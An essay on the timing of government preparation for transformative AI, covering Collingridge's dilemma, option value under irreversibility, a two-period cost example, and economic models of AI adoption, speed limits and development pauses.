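# The Costs of Preparing Too Early or Too Late for Transformative AI

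## What it means to prepare too early or too late

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society on a scale comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system counts as transformative because of its effects on work, wealth and power once people use it, regardless of how it works, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The study, published by the American research organisation RAND and largely drafted by language models under the researchers' direction, also separates three events that discussions of AI often treat as one: a laboratory shows that a system can do something, firms and public bodies put the system to use,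 and society changes as a result. The gaps between these events may be long or short, and a preparation that would be early for one event may be late for another.

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, or whether it will. A timeline is a forecast that assigns probabilities to possible arrival dates, and informed people defend timelines ranging from months to decades. Governments have to decide whether to act before they find out who is right. Preparation covers everything they might do in advance, including building the ability to act later, making rules, restricting development, and adapting social institutions.

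Every preparation has a lead time, which is the time between the decision to make it and the day it works. A preparation is too late if the need for it arises before then. If a testing institute takes three years to staff and the system it ought to test appears in two, the government was already late on the day it decided, although nothing had yet gone wrong. "Too early" is harder to define because it can happen in two ways. A preparation may stand idle and cost money every year until it is needed, or it may suit a future that never comes and go on doing harm after the spending stops. How far each danger applies depends a good deal on what a government is preparing.

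### Four kinds of preparation

Capacity means the staff, information, testing ability and legal powers that a government needs to act competently later. One example is a public body that can test AI systems, such as Britain's AI Security Institute or the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If transformative AI is far off, the government pays for salaries and computing time for years before the body's work matters much, and its tools become outdated. Benchmarks, the standard tests by which researchers compare AI systems, become outdated especially fast. One called MMLU, with questions from 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when the language model GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent against roughly 90 for human experts. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent, and the leading models' scores have since become so close that the test hardly separates them. Sarma and colleagues, who give these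 figures, say that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. A government that had bought the 2020 test would have had little to show for the money three years later unless it had kept testers who could write a new one. An institute that gets access to a model only when it goes on sale is too late, because a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a worry from the moment it exists.

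Binding rules are laws and regulations that developers or users must obey. One example is the European Union's AI Act, which Chesterman, writing in *When to Regulate AI* while the Act was still being prepared, called the first major legislation governing AI. A rule comes too early when lawmakers write it for a form of the technology that then gives way to another, leaving a misfit rule that binds people to precautions against the wrong thing. Chesterman warns that regulators who aim at near-term threats may end up endlessly trying to catch up. A rule comes too late when people have already arranged their affairs around the technology, so the law must force them to change when earlier it could have guided their choices. The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) adds that organisations keep putting AI into critical infrastructure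 and other high-stakes settings, where people may notice the bad consequences only after serious harm.

A restriction on development limits what anyone may build, or how fast. Chesterman thinks that if general AI truly threatened human existence, the threat could justify a ban on research like the restrictions on biological and chemical weapons. When he wrote, no major jurisdiction had supported such a ban. As an example of a harmful restriction, he cites the limit that the United States placed on stem-cell research in 2001, and says that one of the main consequences was that American researchers fell behind their counterparts abroad. That example applies to a restriction that one country adopts alone, but much less to one that all the leading countries keep together. A restriction comes too late once a developer has trained a model and published it for anyone to copy, because a ban on training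 that model then achieves nothing. Unlike every other preparation, restrictions can also delay the arrival of transformative AI, which gives the other preparations more time.

Social adaptation means changing the institutions that will have to absorb the shock, such as unemployment insurance. Payments can wait until job losses and falling wages show up in the statistics, so nobody needs a forecast to decide when to start paying. But the funding and administration behind them must be prepared earlier. Sarma and colleagues point out that budget room, retraining places and benefits that follow workers from job to job all take years of legislative and administrative work. A government that moves too early raises contributions for a wave of unemployment that has not come, or designs its scheme around the wrong trades. One that moves too late has a sound law but no office able to pay people. Sarma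 and colleagues add that even this staged approach assumes a disruption spread over years, and that a sudden loss of office jobs across many sectors could overwhelm retraining, because comparable new work might not appear in time.

### The asymmetry argument and the reply to it

The usual argument for acting early compares the consequences of each error. A government that prepares too early wastes some money, while one that prepares too late may face irreversible harm, meaning harm that cannot be undone or that would cost much more to undo than the original step did. Let *p* be the chance that transformative AI comes before a government would otherwise be ready, *H* the extra harm of being unready, and *C* the cost of preparing now. Preparing now is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If the harm is a hundred times the cost, a 2% chance is enough. Doubt about short timelines is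 therefore no reason to wait, provided that the harm is that large and the cost that small.

Sarma and colleagues present a similar case for preparing early before giving the counterargument. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, developers release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, systems fail in settings where failure has serious consequences, regulation is chaotic, and better-organised countries pull ahead. If it arrives in 2050 and governments began preparing in the 2020s, the apparent loss is some early investment in testing, technical talent and monitoring, all of which would have been useful anyway.

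They weigh this against the costs of acting on a speculative scenario. Money spent on it cannot go to present problems. Premature or badly designed regulation brings compliance costs that large firms can bear and start-ups cannot. Barriers to open-source development may concentrate power in a few laboratories, and constraints may severely limit defensive uses of existing AI. Rules also deter people from starting some research, and no one can count the projects lost this way. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, has made a fuller case for waiting along some of these lines. The asymmetry argument also has no natural stopping point, since one can defend any further expense by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

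Both lists are arguments about kinds of loss, and neither is based on measurement. They also concern different preparations. The argument for acting early covers the loss from building capacity too soon, through testing, talent and monitoring, while the reply is almost entirely about the loss from binding rules and restrictions. Both can be right, because building capacity twenty years too soon may waste little while writing a licensing law five years too soon may do great harm, and proving the first does not prove the second. In the inequality, the argument for acting early requires *C* to be small and bounded. If a rule entrenches a few large firms for decades, its *C* may itself be irreversible, and the comparison is then between two large, uncertain harms, with no asymmetry to favor acting early.

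One asymmetry remains, in how much attention the two kinds of harm get. The harms of lateness, as Sarma and colleagues describe them, are vivid and can be traced to a failure to prepare, while the harms of bad early rules are diffuse and slow, so officials are likely to give them too little weight. Sarma and colleagues respond by recommending actions that have value in every scenario, such as building expertise, testing, tracking trends and taking part in international forums. This is good advice about capacity. On security, they go further and say that policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, but the cost they weigh against being unprepared is again that of testing infrastructure built too early. This leaves open the harder question of when to bind developers or stop them.

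### Collingridge's dilemma

The question of when to prepare for a new technology is older than AI. David Collingridge gave it its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, control "has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), found that later scholars cite this dilemma far more often than they engage with the argument around it, most of which concerns how to escape the dilemma.

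The information half of the dilemma is that, early on, people lack knowledge good enough to justify interference, and study does not always supply it. Chesterman gives the example of a 1906 Royal Commission on the risks of motor cars in Britain, which thought the chief danger was the dust they threw up. The commission studied cars early, and the dust was a real nuisance, but it could not have foreseen mass motoring from the behaviour of the few cars then on the road. Transport now produces about a quarter of all energy-related carbon dioxide emissions. If Parliament had acted at once and thoroughly on the commission's chief worry, it might have controlled the dust without addressing emissions.

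The power half of the dilemma concerns entrenchment, in which a technology becomes hard to change because many other things have come to depend on it. Liebert and Schmidt's *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) describes the end state as a web of interdependent technologies, in which development runs on like a train on a track. Lead in petrol, which Collingridge also wrote about, is an example. The additive let engines run at higher compression, which made cars more powerful. Ethyl alcohol would have had much the same effect, according to the BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?*, so there was an alternative at the outset. Carmakers then built engines that needed the better fuel, refiners supplied it, and drivers got used to the performance. When critics later asked for the lead to be removed, its defenders could reply that unleaded petrol would have a lower octane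 rating, so engines would need lower compression, which would bring other problems. The Oxford Lead Symposium collected an example of this argument. Each step in it is reasonable, and change can become harder in this way without anyone being careless. By the European Environment Agency's reckoning, leaded petrol put about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into the air in the United States and Europe at its peak in the mid-1970s, and it took until 2012 for nearly all countries to give it up.

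Collingridge's account of energy planning, which he called the "hedging circle", is closer still to the question of preparing for AI. Planners do not know how much electricity people will want, so they forecast high as a precaution and build large central power stations to match. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand rises to meet the forecast, which then appears to have been right. The circle continues because planners take the cost of a mistake to be the cost of failing to supply, so expansion always looks safer than investment in energy efficiency or small local sources. Genus and Stirling say that later experience has shown this reasoning to be fallacious.

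This is the asymmetry argument in another industry, where one error is vivid and the other is hardly counted. The parallel is limited, since hiring testers does not bring about the technology they test. But some policies that governments adopt to prepare for transformative AI could hasten its arrival. Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasts help shape what they predict, because optimistic ones attract money and talent and may speed development. They also recommend steady public support for AI research and computing whatever the timeline. A government that subsidised its own developers because it expected short timelines would help make those timelines true, and would then take the result as proof that it had been right.

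Collingridge found other obstacles besides entrenchment. Competition between firms or countries narrows the range of options until everyone is trying to do the same thing slightly better. Experts become dogmatic, and sometimes only a few of them dominate a field. His example was Robert Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings helped establish a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Large scale also makes mistakes slow to correct. Genus and Stirling list his signs of an inflexible technology as long lead time, large unit size, high capital cost and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these in nuclear power, system-built high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. The hardware for advanced AI looks inflexible by the same criteria. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs cost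 between 100 million and a billion dollars, with long cycles of procurement and construction behind the computing. The software is more flexible, since a developer that runs its own model can change it for every user at once. Whether a government can make the developer do so depends on its legal powers, and hence on its capacity.

### His remedy and its critics

Collingridge's advice, as Chesterman summarises it, was to work on the power half of the problem by keeping decisions about technology flexible or reversible, rather than trying to anticipate every risk. Genus and Stirling distinguish several properties that he wanted decisions and technologies to have.

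A decision is corrigible if people can find out that it was wrong and correct it. It is controllable if correcting it is cheap, quick and effective. David Collingridge called the expense of applying the remedy the "control cost", and advised choosing options with low fixed costs when nobody can know the control cost in advance, because less money is lost if they fail. A decision keeps options open if it avoids reliance on any one technology, for example by using many small units instead of a few giant plants. A decision is insensitive to error if people discover and remedy a mistake quickly, and if choosing wrongly would "make little difference to the final pay-off".

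Collingridge had technologies in mind, but the same tests apply to preparations. A government that wants to learn to test AI, for example, can hire a team and rent computing power by the month, or it can build a national laboratory around one design of chip. If AI research changes direction, the team can retrain and the government can let the lease lapse, while the laboratory must find a new purpose or close. The laboratory may well be cheaper per test if nothing changes, and Collingridge accepted that flexibility means losing economies of scale. Economists would say that the team has option value, because it is worth something to keep a choice open until more is known. Winter and Bullock's proposal of "radical optionality" applies the same idea to AI policy as a whole. Binding rules and restrictions are harder to assess, because their control cost depends less on their wording than on who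 comes to rely on them.

Collingridge's remedy rested on a view of knowledge that conflicts with much of the current debate. He took from Karl Popper the idea that people will always be wrong about some things and should arrange to find out, and from the political scientist Charles Lindblom a preference for small steps in which those affected take part. He distrusted methods that convert deep ignorance into a single set of probabilities. The inequality in the asymmetry argument is such a method. Nobody has been able to check its *p*, because AGI has never arrived and no forecaster has a track record on it. A follower of Collingridge would still prepare, but would choose preparations that do tolerably well whatever *p* is and be suspicious of any whose value depends heavily on *p*.

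Liebert and Schmidt show that Collingridge's dilemma depends on assumptions about time, knowledge and who has the power to act, and that he never says precisely what "early" and "late" mean. Without dates the dilemma cannot be wrong, because any failure of control can be blamed on acting too early or too late. In their reading, he also pictures technology as moving in a line from science to market, with regulators outside the process, and says little about the researchers and others who shape it from within. Genus and Stirling report that other scholars made a similar complaint, that he separates technology too sharply from society, and that he replied, somewhat defensively, that the story of technology obviously includes its social side. Genus and Stirling's own criticism is that he wanted decisions to be open to the people they affect but gave no guidance on how to identify those people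 or how to give them influence against powerful interests.

Two other objections to Collingridge's criteria apply directly to AI, and they point in opposite directions. Liebert and Schmidt observe that taking the criteria seriously might mean nobody develops new technologies at all, since few are easily reversible from the start. The criteria would seem to forbid transformative AI outright, because it by definition changes society on the scale of industrialisation. Genus and Stirling worry instead that small, correctable steps may be too slow where a danger calls for urgent change on a broad scale. They give climate change as an example and leave the tension unresolved. A government preparing for AI could run into both objections at once, because a restriction on development strict enough to satisfy the criteria for the technology could itself be the sort of large, hard-to-correct decision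 that Collingridge told governments to avoid.

### Whether knowledge still arrives in time

Collingridge's argument does not depend on speed and would hold even for a technology that took fifty years to spread. Lawyers and policy scholars call the difficulty that speed creates the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives reasons for the problem, including that developers know more than the officials who govern them and that interest groups lobby. It also raises the possibility that AI will worsen the problem in other fields by speeding up research in areas such as biotechnology.

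Two dates and a lead time show how the two difficulties fit together. *K* is the date by which people know enough about a technology's effects to justify changing it, *E* is the date by which entrenchment has made it hard to change, and *L* is the time needed to put a remedy in place. Informed control comes in time only if *K* + *L* falls before *E*. Collingridge feared that *K* alone would usually fall after *E*. He proposed delaying *E* and shortening *L*.

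Fast progress almost certainly brings *E* forward. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI in robots and other machines, contrasts the local, fixed systems of earlier automation with models and platforms that firms can reuse across sectors. The new systems also take over tasks within jobs, where older ones took over whole jobs or stages of production. This makes the disruption harder to see, so *K* may come later even as *E* comes earlier. The paper describes a possible, but not universal, sequence in which systems are deployed before their effects become visible, and the effects become visible before officials respond. Generative AI, which produces text and images, has so far followed this sequence fairly closely. Firms released the systems quickly, policy trailed, and many of the risks became apparent only after wide use.

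Speed can also bring knowledge sooner. A technology that millions of people adopt in a year yields evidence in a year, where the motor car took decades. And while nobody could test cars in advance for their effect on the climate, testers can learn some of what an AI system can do by trying it in the laboratory before release. For dangerous capabilities, then, *K* can come before *E* if testers have access and the tests are sound. Those conditions are hard to meet. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematical problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. The arrangement resembles Kehoe's. When the firms under scrutiny supply much of the evidence, it may arrive early and still not be something a legislature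 can rely on.

AI's effects on work and politics can't be previewed in this way. People learn about them as the technology is used, and that use makes the technology harder to change. The original dilemma still applies here, and may be worse, because governments that once had years to watch and adjust may have only months.

Another reason for doubt is that lack of knowledge has not been the only obstacle to action. AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that researchers had designed to last, and Sarma and colleagues note that policy did not change dramatically in response to any one of these events. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and when a system crosses one, people argue about what it means. If governments behave this way, *L* is the most important term, and it includes the time officials take to agree that something has happened.

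They concede that many of the preparations they describe would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines, and conclude that governments should begin at once and favour preparations that can be finished quickly. This follows for a testing team, which is of some use when half-built, but less clearly for a new system of unemployment insurance, which pays nobody until it is complete. If a preparation would take longer than the time remaining, a government can only settle for a cruder version or try to delay transformative AI by restricting development, which would have drawbacks if the short timeline was wrong.

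## The value of waiting for more information

Suppose a government owns a wild valley that a power company wants to dam, and nobody yet knows how much people will value the valley in thirty years. If the government refuses the dam and few people turn out to care about the valley, it can still build. If it allows the dam and many people turn out to care, it cannot get the valley back. Refusing for now therefore has an additional value, called option value, that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out, because only refusal lets the government use what it learns later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analyzed this value for cases like the valley, and Claude Henry described the same "irreversibility effect" in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). The effect holds even for a government that cares only about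 average outcomes.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applies the idea to firms. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and next year will prove to be worth either 150 or 60, with equal chances. Its average value is 105, so building now gains 5 on average. A firm that waits a year will build only if the factory is worth 150, so it has an even chance of gaining 50, or 25 on average. Leaving aside interest and a year's lost profit, waiting is worth five times as much as building now, even though building now already looked profitable.

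Waiting for more information has value only if the firm cannot get its money back once it has built, the information arrives before it has to decide, and it can still build afterwards. If a competitor takes the market in the meantime, the firm learns the answer but cannot act on it.

There is also an option between waiting and committing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy an AI system fully, wait, or run a small pilot that earns nothing but teaches the firm how to use the technology. In the model, greater uncertainty makes both waiting and piloting more valuable and leaves the value of full deployment unchanged. Piloting is better than waiting when the skill it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari works for a venture capital firm and writes about companies, but a government that builds capacity is doing something similar, since a testing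 team learns things that officials could not learn by watching, without committing anyone to a particular law.

### Which step is irreversible

Option value can support either delaying AI regulation or adopting it early, depending on which step is irreversible. If adopting a rule is the irreversible step, the government should wait. But if the spread of the technology is irreversible, the government should adopt rules or restrictions early, because firms will carry on unless someone stops them, and doing nothing would not keep the option open.

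Climate economists faced the same problem. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before anyone is sure of the damage. The equipment that cuts emissions is expensive and has little other use, which is a reason to wait until the damage is certain. Charles Kolstad analysed the two effects together in *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996). The prospect of learning more strengthens both reasons, so it does not by itself determine whether a government should act early or wait. Irreversibility also does extra damage only if people later want to undo the step.

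In *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), Gollier, Jullien and Treich asked whether a society that expects better science should be more careful today. They found that the answer depends on people's preferences, even before considering what is reversible. Expecting good information is a reason to take more risk now, because people will be able to respond well to what they learn. But the news may be bad, and a prudent society keeps something in reserve for that. For a standard family of preferences, they showed that the reason for caution outweighs the reason for risk only if prudence, the tendency to save more as the future becomes more uncertain, is more than twice as strong as risk aversion, a condition that few legislators could check for their voters.

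### A two-period example

A small example compares the two irreversibilities. A government can adopt a rule that costs society *C* = 10 in every period it is in force. The danger is real with probability *p* = 0.2, in which case the technology does harm worth *H* = 100 in period two unless a rule prevents it. By period two, everyone knows whether the danger is real. A rule adopted in period one prevents all the harm, while a rule adopted in period two fails to prevent a share *s* of it. If the danger is not real, a rule already in force stays in force with probability *q*.

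Here *q* is the chance that a rule stays in force after the reason for it is gone. A rule can persist because legislatures are busy with other matters, the agency that runs it has staff to keep, and firms that have paid to comply may like that it makes entry harder for newcomers. The share of the harm that can no longer be avoided by the time there is proof is *s*. It may be close to one for a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and close to zero for a service that its developer can switch off. Later sections examine the evidence on how large *q* and *s* are in practice.

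Acting now costs 10 in period one. In period two it costs another 10 if society needs the rule, which has probability 0.2, or if society doesn't need the rule but still has it, which has probability 0.8 × *q*. The expected total is 12 + 8*q*. Waiting costs nothing in period one. In period two, if society needs the rule, waiting costs 10 for the late rule and 100*s* for the harm that gets through, so its expected total is 2 + 20*s*. Acting now has the lower expected cost when *s* is greater than 0.5 + 0.4*q*.

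If the government can repeal the rule easily, it should act early whenever late action would miss more than half the harm. If an unneeded rule has an even chance of surviving, early action is better only when late action would miss more than 70 per cent. If the rule is permanent, the threshold rises to 90 per cent, but with these figures early action is never better than waiting, even above that threshold. A late rule that misses more than 90 per cent of the harm saves less than 10 and costs 10, so a government that had waited would do better to accept the harm. Waiting therefore costs at most 20, which is also the cost of a permanent rule.

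In the example, the news is worth 8, because there is an 80 per cent chance that it will spare society a second-period rule costing 10. A government that waited gets all 8 if its late rule works. A government that acted early gets 8 × (1 − *q*), which is also 8 if it can repeal its rule freely. Early action therefore gives up option value only to the extent that the rule is hard to repeal.

The answer depends heavily on *p* and *H*. In general, acting now is cheaper when *s* exceeds *C* × [1 + (1 − *p*)*q*] ÷ (*p* × *H*).

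| Chance of harm (*p*) | Size of harm (*H*) | Acting now is cheaper if *s* exceeds, when *q* = 0 | The same, when *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 100 | never | never |
| 50% | 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

With a harm of 100, whether early action is worthwhile depends on *s* when *p* is 20 per cent, but early action is never worthwhile when *p* is 10 per cent. Nobody can estimate the chance of a serious AI harm to within a factor of two, so for moderate harms the example cannot show whether to act early. For very large harms it nearly can, since even a 1 per cent chance makes early action worthwhile unless late action would prevent almost all of the harm. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a full model of economic growth.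 They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction from transformative AI, even when the risk is small.

Their advice is to spend more on safety research, which costs little compared with the harm and restricts nobody. It would be a mistake to apply that advice unchanged to a ban on development. If transformative AI is as valuable as its supporters expect, the cost of stopping it is also very large, and *C* in the bottom row of the table would no longer be 10.

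Capacity, such as testers and legal powers, works differently in the example. It reduces harm only by making late action more effective, which lowers *s*. Suppose late action would miss 70 per cent of the harm, so that waiting costs 16. A testing institute that costs 1 a period and cuts the missed share to 30 per cent lowers the total cost of waiting to 10, including its own cost, compared with at least 12 for acting now. The best plan in this case, which neither side of the usual argument quite recommends, is to build the institute at once and wait for more information before deciding on the rule.

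The example assumes that the truth becomes known in period two regardless of what anyone does. Four recent economic models of AI mostly differ on this assumption.

### When knowledge comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) also assume that knowledge arrives with time, however few people use the technology. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, each sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how productive the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes the planner a little more confident that there won't be one.

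In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and then speed up. Their example starts with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to occur. By their formula, the planner's estimate of the risk falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40. They assume that half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back after a disaster, and that the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and the old one at 2 per cent, but almost 60 years when the new technology grows at 3.8 per cent.

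Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a better technology should spread more slowly, because it does more damage if it goes wrong and because, when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay gives up little of it. Firms bear only part of the damage, so without regulation they adopt too quickly. Slowing adoption therefore calls for early regulation, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use sector by sector or keeping the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

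The growth result reverses when the damage is small compared with what the technology produces. Faster growth then justifies faster adoption, although adoption should still be gradual. Acemoglu and Lensman add that moving faster may be best if rules or other measures can prevent misuse.

Acemoglu and Lensman's figures of 40 and 60 years should not be read as estimates for AI. Both technologies start out equally productive in the illustration, so society loses almost nothing in the first years of delay. The model also works only if the new technology grows more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future, 4 per cent here, so it cannot represent the explosive growth that some forecasters expect from transformative AI. The assumption about learning is even more doubtful. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology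 is in wide use. But if the danger depends on how capable the systems are, 20 years without serious harm from weak systems are little evidence that strong ones are safe, and a planner would have no good reason to grow more confident each year.

### When knowledge comes only through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning and gets a different answer. In the model, a planner chooses how widely people use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that anyone notices in the first period equals the share of possible use that has taken place, so nobody learns anything if AI isn't used.

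For example, suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 for each unit of use, the damage is 4 if it is harmful, and the planner gives period two a weight of 0.9. A planner who ignored learning would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 25 per cent. If adoption is reversible, a planner who counts the value of learning would adopt fully at any chance up to about 39 per cent, because full use reveals whether AI is harmful and the planner can stop if it is. These figures follow from Gans's payoffs, but one condition in his manuscript has a sign that doesn't.

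If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from use brings the best levels of adoption for optimists and pessimists closer together. An optimist who puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn, but does best to adopt at about 69 per cent when there is. This gives a good chance of finding the harm while leaving less adoption to regret. A pessimist who puts the chance of harm at 28 per cent would not adopt at all without learning, but with it does best to adopt at about 42 per cent, in the hope that good news will justify the rest. If a laboratory can find the harm without anyone using the system, there is no need to adopt early in order to learn. Learning then either makes no difference or favours delay, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

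So the advice reverses depending on whether testers can find a harm before release. Laboratory tests would miss many of the social effects that mainly concern Gans. His example is schools, where AI may make pupils harder to assess and so less motivated, but may also give them new ways to learn over a longer period. No trial before release would show how these effects balance. His argument is strong for harms of that kind but much weaker for a system that could help someone make a pathogen. In that case, learning by use means learning from an attack, and a planner who stops in the second period cannot undo the damage from the first.

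There are intermediate steps between the laboratory and full release. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, written for a general audience, argues for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a system may go straight to the public or must go through a restricted trial, and then use any trial results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They find that a tax on expected harm is not enough, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe each developer's beliefs.

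Gans also finds that social adaptation, such as investment in unemployment insurance or cyber defence, can substitute for some information about a technology's harms. Adaptation reduces the damage a harmful technology does, so knowing in advance whether it is harmful is worth less. When adoption is reversible and people learn through use, this weakens the case for adopting quickly to find out. The substitution matters for harms that nobody can foresee.

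### When the firm knows more than the regulator

Both of these planners choose for the whole economy. In practice, a firm decides how far to scale a technology and usually knows more than the officials watching it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this situation, with people learning both by scaling up a technology and by letting time pass. The technology is either good or bad, and scaling it up can't be reversed. The firm is less cautious than society, because other people bear some of the harm or because the firm takes an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly how its interests differ from society's, so it looks for the policy that does best in the worst case.

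Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator can use a speed limit to manage a better-informed firm. The regulator works out the path it would choose given its own information, and forbids the firm to get ahead of that path. The limit rises as evidence of safety comes in and stays the same when the evidence is bad. The firm can always go more slowly, and pays nothing as long as it stays below the limit. The regulator doesn't need the firm's private information because the firm is more eager to proceed than the regulator is. If the firm learns something that makes even it hold back, society would want to hold back too. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), studied a version of this problem and arrived at a fixed tax on risky research together with a hard quota on experiments.

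They also prove that, of the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never want to replace later. This matters for governments that cannot bind their successors. A tax that looked sensible at first might look pointless three years later, and a firm that expected the government to drop it would act accordingly.

The guarantee protects against the regulator's ignorance about the firm but not about the technology, because the path the regulator would choose still depends on its own estimate of the chance that the technology is bad. The height of the limit therefore depends on the uncertain *p* from the two-period example. The result also depends on the firm being too eager. A limit could not speed up a firm that was too slow, for example because competitors would copy its discoveries.

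In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that the 2023 open letter asking for a pause on large AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, since scaling had taught people a lot and had not caused significant harm. They thought that any policy action might still be some way off. This is consistent with their theory, because a limit set above what any firm is doing does not burden anyone. But officials still need to measure how far each firm has gone, revise the limit as evidence arrives and stop firms that pass it. A government that starts building that capacity only when the limit begins to matter will be late. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should decide and how to enforce it.

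### When bought time has to be used

In these three models, information arrives because time passes or people use the technology. Another reason to go slowly is to give researchers time to make the technology safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026), a different economist from Gans, asks what that time is worth. He models a laboratory during an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything. The laboratory divides its computing power among making stronger AI models, safety research, and serving customers. Operating a model adds danger every month, and each advance to a stronger model adds danger that doesn't depend on how long the advance takes. Safety research reduces both kinds of danger.

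The value of a month's pause is *mA* − *w*, where *A* is the total danger still ahead, *m* is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the danger of running the existing model for another month. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory going at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a total danger of 1.386. At the start, a month of research at the usual rate removes about 8.6 per cent of that, or 0.119, while running the existing model adds 0.002, so a pause is clearly worthwhile. The value of a pause falls as the models become more dangerous, and becomes negative shortly before the end of month 16, when running the existing model for another month adds more danger than the research removes.

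Whether a pause helps depends on *m*, which is zero if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a pause only adds exposure. Gan also considers rules that slow development by limiting the share of computing power that goes to it. In one case the 18 months stretch to 30, and with useless safety research the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring laboratories to do their research with older models raises it by 16.8 points. The same restriction can lower or raise the danger depending on how well safety research works, which nobody has measured.

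An early pause is an exception. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even when safety research is useless, because the laboratory's stock of chips keeps growing and it later moves through the dangerous stages faster. This result assumes that moving faster doesn't make each advance more dangerous. Many critics of pauses think it does, and if they are right the exception may disappear.

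Gan then asks whether a government can promise to limit both danger and delay, and so guard against preparing too late and too early. He sets the limit on danger at about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies and the limit on delay at 12 months, roughly the time a rival country would need to catch up. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as his scenario assumes, no policy can meet both limits. If it is at least 69 per cent as productive, a laboratory can meet both by spending a year on safety research and then repeating the original schedule with only part of its much larger computing power. Customers would then lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services. Gan has no answer for productivity between 57 and 69 per cent.

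These numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says they are not estimates. The 75 per cent figure is far above what most AI researchers believe, though he reports that the two thresholds stay the same with lower figures if the limit on danger falls in proportion. His results on timing are more useful. If later models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learned early goes out of date, the best time to start a year's pause moves from the beginning to month nine. Starting at once would still cut the chance of catastrophe by 44.8 percentage points, about three fewer than the 47.9 from starting in month nine.

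### What the models leave out

In the models of Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Koh and Sanguanmoo, the regulator can loosen its limits at no cost whenever the evidence allows. In the terms of the two-period example, these models study *s* and set *q* at zero. Acemoglu and Lensman let some sectors become stuck with the new technology, as does Gans in his irreversible case, but nobody becomes stuck with the rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator would not want to abandon a good speed limit, but their result does not cover a regulator that wants to raise the limit when the firms that benefit from it persuade the legislature not to. These models therefore support early limits on the assumption that the government can remove them later, and whether governments do so is an empirical question. In Gan's model, the regulator commits to a rule before it knows how productive safety research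 is and never finds out, so it cannot relax a rule that turns out to be stricter than necessary. But the rule ends with the development period, so Gan does not study rules that last longer.

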